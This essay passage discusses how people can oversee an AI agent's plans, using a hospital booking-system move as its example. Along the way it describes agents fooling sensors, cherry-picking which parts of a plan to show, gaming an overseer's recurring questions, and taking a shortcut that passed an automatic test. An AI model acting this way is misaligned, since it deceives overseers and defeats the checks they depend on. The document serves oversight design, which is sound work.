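ARC warns of a similar danger when people keep improving their sensors. Each improvement may stop the tricks they know about, and the AI system may behave well for a long time before it finds a trick that defeats all the sensors. ARC still sees value in having many redundant sensors and in using other AI systems to look for ways to fool them. The task is easier if people only have to decide whether observations could be the result of tampering, and can reject anything suspicious. At the hospital, a second AI system could look for ways the preview could be right while patients are still worse off.

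### A preview the overseer chooses

An overseer can also wait until the agent has submitted its plan before deciding what the preview covers. Suppose the agent has worked out the move carefully for 10 of the 40 clinics and only sketched the rest. If the agent chooses which three clinics to show, it will pick from those 10. If the overseer picks three at random, the chance that all three are among those 10 is about 1%.

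Random selection is most useful when the agent has to commit to the details first. The hospital could require a written schedule for every clinic before the overseer picks any. Otherwise, the agent could wait for the selection and write convincing schedules for only those clinics.

The overseer can also ask for a kind of evidence the agent didn't use when searching for a plan. *Some hacky ELK ideas* suggests holding back whole types of data, and expects this to work best when faking the withheld data would take separate work from faking the rest. If the agent chose its plan by predicted queues and missed appointments, the overseer could ask a separate system to predict how many patients each clinic will see and how many will complain. If appointments vanished, the figures the agent used would improve, but both new ones would probably get worse.

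The overseer still has to choose useful questions and understand the answers. If the overseer always asks how many patients the clinics will see, and the agent learns from the overseer's decisions, later plans may keep that number high by filling clinics with short, unnecessary visits. Changing some of the questions each time would make this harder, but the agent could still learn to avoid only the problems that overseers recognise.

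## Deciding how much detail to ask for

An overseer who can choose what a preview covers also has to decide when to stop asking questions. Each extra question takes somebody's time and delays the plan, and the answer may make the overseer more confident without improving the decision. The value of information is how much it improves the decision's outcome on average, so it is zero if no possible answer would change the decision.

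Suppose that approving the hospital's plan gains 10 if the plan is good and loses 50 if it is bad, in units of £10,000. Rejecting it is worth 0. If p is the chance that the plan is good, approval is worth on average:

10p − 50(1 − p)

If 80% of such plans are good, approving one has an expected value of −2, so an overseer who knows nothing more should reject the plan. Approval has a positive expected value only when the probability that the plan is good is above about 83%.

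Suppose a check flags 80% of bad plans and 10% of good ones. Out of 100 plans, it flags 16 of the 20 bad ones and 8 of the 80 good ones, which leaves 72 good plans and 4 bad ones. If the overseer approves only those 76, the good plans gain £7.2 million at £100,000 each, and the bad ones lose £2 million at £500,000 each. The net gain averages £52,000 across the 100 plans, so the check is worth up to £52,000 per plan. A perfect check would be worth £80,000, so no preview of this plan is worth more than that, however detailed it is.

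A long, pleasant simulation might instead raise the overseer's confidence that the plan is good from 80% to 95% without helping them tell good plans from bad ones. The overseer would then approve the plan, expecting a gain of 7, although its expected value is still −2. Without the simulation, they would have rejected the plan and lost nothing.

An overseer whose plan has passed the check should also be about 95% sure, because 72 of the 76 plans that pass are good. The other overseer is just as confident but has no reason to be. Before asking for more detail, it therefore helps to name an answer that would change the decision. For example, the eye clinic's seven clerks can handle 60 calls an hour only if each booking takes seven minutes or less, so the overseer could decide in advance to reject the plan if a trial shows that bookings take longer.

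### Results of similar projects

Often the most useful detail is how similar plans turned out in the past, rather than anything about the plan itself. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. This approach, which they call the inside view, makes forecasts too optimistic because people start from the plan and scenarios of how it will unfold.

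The outside view starts from what happened to similar projects. Suppose ten other hospitals each planned a nine-month move to a new booking system, and the moves took 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 12, 12, 14, 15 and 20 months. Only three finished on time. Going by these records, a 14-month deadline would give the head of outpatient services about an 80% chance of meeting it. Planners call this method reference class forecasting.

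Past results can matter more than a good check. In the example above, the overseer believed that 80% of such plans were good. If one sentence about results at other hospitals shows that only half are, a plan that passes the check has an 82% chance of being good. Approving it then has a slightly negative expected value, which reverses the decision.

In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman compares forecasting from similar projects to guessing a woman's height. The best first guess is the average for her city, and it should go up if her son plays centre for his school basketball team. He also recalls a project of his own for which a comparison with other teams gave a grim forecast that proved extremely accurate. He calls the accuracy a fluke, and argues only that a well-chosen set of projects shows roughly what to expect.

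The hospital has reason to look, because large projects often go far over budget. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, cites research in which overruns of 50% were common and overruns above 100% were not unusual. Simulating many random runs doesn't seem to have prevented this. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, a review for the British government, reports that projects relying on traditional methods, including such simulations, have had large overruns and delays.

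Britain has required reference class forecasting for major projects since 2003. But Park points out that its inventors meant it to correct honest mistakes, and that politics also affects public projects. An AI agent trained on approvals may have a similar bias. If it picks the comparison projects, it may pick ones that went well, so the overseer should choose the comparison projects before seeing how they turned out.

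Choosing which past projects to compare a plan with is difficult even for an honest planner. If an AI agent will manage a hospital move, earlier moves managed by people may be a poor guide, and so may an agent's record on software projects. Ten projects are also too few for a precise estimate. If three of the ten finished on time, the true on-time rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Kahneman and Lovallo also describe the opposite error. People can be too cautious when they judge each risk alone, because they overlook how gains and losses even out over many decisions. Suppose a plan has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 20. A hospital that approves one such plan has a 20% chance of losing money. If it approves 20 of them, and they succeed or fail independently, its chance of losing money overall is about 9%. An overseer who demands a lot of detail about every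 plan of this kind may be trying to remove a risk that the hospital can easily bear.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

Past results show only how often similar plans fail. To find out what is wrong with this one, a team can run an exercise called a premortem. Collins describes the usual steps in *The premortem*. A leader explains the plan to the team and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading their reasons aloud, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. In one military project, a team member who had been silent until then pointed out that the software wouldn't run well on the laptops used in the field.

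The research most often cited for premortems is a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were good. But Collins points out that Klein's 2007 article about the premortem describes the result as a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly.

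A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes, did assess quality. Teams drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible, suggested more effective changes, and were better at finding the rare, serious problems that the real project's planners had missed. This is the best evidence that a premortem can reveal real faults in a plan.

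Other experiments measured confidence instead. Veinott and colleagues had 178 students judge a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Imagining the plan's failure lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, asked 53 students about a plan for a university's response to a security breach. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, the effect was about the same whether people worked alone or in groups, so an overseer with no team could also try imagining a plan's failure.

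A premortem can lower an overseer's confidence without improving their judgement. If it lowers their belief from 95% to 80% for every plan, good or bad, they will reject every plan. Rejecting every plan is worth 0, compared with −2 for approving every plan and 5.2 for using a check that separates good plans from bad ones. The premortem helps further only if someone follows up the reasons it produces.

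*Problems with Premortems* (2021), by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved word puzzles. Imagining failure made people less confident, especially compared with imagining success. But they also blamed more of the failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to act to improve their results. At the hospital, a list of reasons for failure that contains only the supplier, the weather and a flu epidemic would be a sign of this problem. The overseer could ask for at least one reason that begins with a decision in the plan.

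The benefit of a premortem over similar methods is also uncertain. For *Improving Planning*, a 2017 master's thesis, Peabody had 52 army cadets plan and carry out field exercises in teams. They committed fewer fouls with a premortem than with the standard military method, and planning took no longer. But in a second experiment with 72 people, a premortem and a worst-case exercise produced about the same number of reasons and solutions. Asking "What is the worst that could happen?" may therefore work about as well.

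### Explaining a different outcome

An overseer can also consider outcomes other than failure. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that people become overconfident partly because they look for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen and disregard the rest. When people listed reasons for and against each possible answer, their confidence became more realistic. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) applied a similar idea to how people judge new evidence and other people's personalities.

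*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) tested whether the alternative has to be the opposite outcome. 307 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, and were asked how success was related to a taste for risk. The information was balanced to show no relation. Before answering, some students explained why the relation might be one of positive, negative or absent, and others explained two of these possibilities in turn.

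| What students explained | Average rating (1 = very negative, 13 = very positive) | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.24 | 0.32 |
| A negative relation | 5.87 | −0.17 |
| A positive relation | 10.12 | 0.65 |
| Two different relations | 8.24 to 8.93 | 0.26 to 0.33 |

Explaining one possibility moved the students' ratings towards it by about two points. Explaining a second returned the ratings to about the level of students who had explained nothing, even when the second possibility wasn't the opposite of the first. The students seem to have then considered other possibilities on their own. In a later study, Hirt and Markman found that this worked only if the alternative was plausible.

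The second explanation removed the bias that the first had caused, but didn't lead students to the answer in the data, which was a rating of 7, meaning no relation. Students who gave two explanations still gave ratings clearly above 7, as did those who gave none. They may have relied on what they already believed about firefighters. Their confidence in their ratings also didn't change.

After reading a simulation in which everything goes well, the head of outpatient services could spend ten minutes writing an explanation of how the move might finish three months late. A slow clean-up of patient records would be a better cause to choose than an earthquake, because it is easier to believe. The head should write the explanation personally, because the students wrote their own and nobody knows whether reading the agent's version would work.

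The method can also fail with experts. Lawyers predicted whether they would reach their goals in real cases, and writing down reasons they might fall short did not improve their calibration.

### A short overview with details underneath

The exercises above help an overseer decide what to ask, but the preview also has to contain the answers. A layered preview starts with a short overview, and the reader can open any part of it to see the assumptions, evidence and example cases behind it. At the hospital, the overseer might open "70% chance of finishing by month nine" and find the assumption that each booking takes six minutes. Opening that assumption would show who timed the bookings and how many they timed. Opening the 10% risk of missed reminders could show three of the simulated runs in which reminders were missed.

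Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, recommend something similar for AI agents' finished work. They want users to be able to click on part of a result and see the steps and reasons behind it. Showing everything at once doesn't work, because agents produce too much. In one example, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a simple question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

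But a short overview alone can hide a serious fault. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then combined the averages, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic test. Only a review of the agent's steps revealed the shortcut.

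At the same laboratory, a researcher could see at once from a simple graph if something was badly wrong, because a walking fly moves its left and right legs in turn. Passi and Singh call for "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency, which means showing the signs that would let a user notice a failure in time to act. For the hospital, one such sign would be the number of appointments in the old and new systems. But the totals would still match if a date error moved every appointment by one day, just as the flies' graph could look normal when every label was off by one video frame. Comparing 20 random appointments in both systems would catch the date error.

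Layers help only if people open the right ones. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, people missed nearly half the wrong answers even though each requirement linked to its evidence. A layered preview should therefore start with the assumptions that could change the decision. The planner can find them by changing one assumption at a time, within reasonable limits, and noting which changes would make rejecting the plan better than approving it. If a booking time of eight minutes would do that, the assumed booking time belongs on the first page. The cost of the training room can stay three layers down because it wouldn't change the decision.

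Giving people more ways to work on a plan doesn't necessarily help them either. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, asked 13 people at an industrial research laboratory to repair faulty plans for teams of AI agents. The basic tools let people edit steps by hand or have a language model rewrite the whole plan. The advanced tools also let them have the model merge steps, split them or rewrite one part. The basic tools led to slightly better plans, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Ten of the 13 inspected a plan carefully before running it. Later in their sessions, which lasted up to almost three hours, they grew tired and began to accept plausible results without checking them.

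The researchers also found that when a language model revised a plan by rewriting all of it, it sometimes changed steps that nobody had asked it to change. A model that rewrote only one part left the rest alone but made more mistakes in how the steps fitted together. An overseer who sends a plan back should therefore ask for a list of the changed steps and recheck the steps that depend on them. This takes less time than reading a whole new preview and is more likely to reveal a new fault.

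### Writing down an estimate first

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. People tend to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Somebody can also compare the recorded view with the outcome later.

As with written scenarios, the overseer can compare their estimates from before and after reading. Suppose the head of outpatient services puts the chance that the plan is good at 80% after reading the plan and the results of similar moves, and at 95% after reading the preview. The odds have risen from 4 to 1 to 19 to 1, which is justified only if the preview contains evidence nearly five times as likely to appear with a good plan as with a bad one. Passing the check described earlier is almost strong enough evidence, because 90% of good plans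 and 20% of bad ones pass, a ratio of 4.5.

Mitchell and colleagues combine this suggestion with many others and recommend using several together. Nobody has tested the whole set. The table shows some of their proposals and the one from Passi and Singh, with the evidence for each.

| Proposal | Example at the hospital | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Record one's own view first | The overseer writes down a chance of success before opening the preview | Tests on short decisions with AI advice |
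| Ask probing questions | The screen asks which assumption the approval rests on | Research on similar prompts in AI-assisted search |
| Plant known errors | A practice plan contains a fault, to see whether the overseer finds it | Anthropic's test of single commands, which measured attention but didn't try to improve it |
| Track requests for evidence | The hospital records whether overseers ask for more when more is at stake | None; new in 2026 |
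| Compare the agent's style with the overseer's fatigue | The hospital checks whether summaries become easier to skim as overseers tire | None; new in 2026 |
| Link results to the steps behind them | The overseer clicks on a forecast to see its assumptions | Small studies of similar displays for finished work |

As Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, the proposals to monitor overseers are a form of workplace surveillance, and people change their behaviour to suit what their employer counts. An overseer whose manager counts requests for evidence can easily make a few pointless ones. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that nobody who benefits from a plan's approval should oversee it. That would rule out the head of outpatient services if the job came with a bonus for opening the new system on time.

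### Stakes and reversibility

The right amount of detail also depends on how much the hospital could lose. The table keeps the same check, 80% good plans and a gain of 10, but varies the loss from a bad plan.

| Loss from a bad plan | Value of approving without the check | Value of approving only if the plan passes | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| 50 | −2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
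| 500 | −92 | −12.8 | 0 |

With a loss of 5, the overseer can approve the plan without the check. If the loss is 500, the check isn't worth doing either, because it misses one bad plan in five and the overseer should reject the plan even if it passes. Approval would make sense only if the check caught more than about 93% of bad plans. When the stakes are high, the overseer therefore needs evidence strong enough to justify approval, not just more pages, and should reject the plan if nobody can supply that evidence.

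Making a plan reversible can be worth more than a better preview. Suppose keeping the hospital's old booking system running for a while would subtract 1 from the value of approving the plan, but cut the loss from a bad plan from 50 to 5. Approval without a check would then be worth 6, compared with 5.2 for using the check without keeping the old system.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. The example supports this as long as a bad plan wouldn't lose too much. If 99% of an agent's plans were good and a bad one lost 50, even a flagged plan would have a 93% chance of being good. The overseer should approve it anyway, so checking would be a waste of time. But if a bad plan lost 500, the check would still be worth about 3.

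It also takes a long record to establish that 99% of an agent's plans are good. Even with no failures, the agent would need to complete about 300 plans, which would take 75 years if the overseer approved four a year. A record of short, harmless tasks would accumulate much faster, but it might not apply to a nine-month move.

Some steps within a plan are also easier to undo than others. The hospital can undo the pilot in step 7 by sending two clinics back to the old system, but switching that system off in step 12 may be final. The overseer could approve the first eight steps after reading a page or two, and decide on the rest after seeing the pilot's results. Those results would be better evidence than any preview, provided the overseer chose the two clinics. Too many separate approvals would bring back approval fatigue, so it makes sense to save them for steps that are hard to undo. Before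 step 12, the overseer could ask for the model's worst runs, sampled separately and shown with their true probability, and for proof that staff have restored a full day's appointments from the backup.
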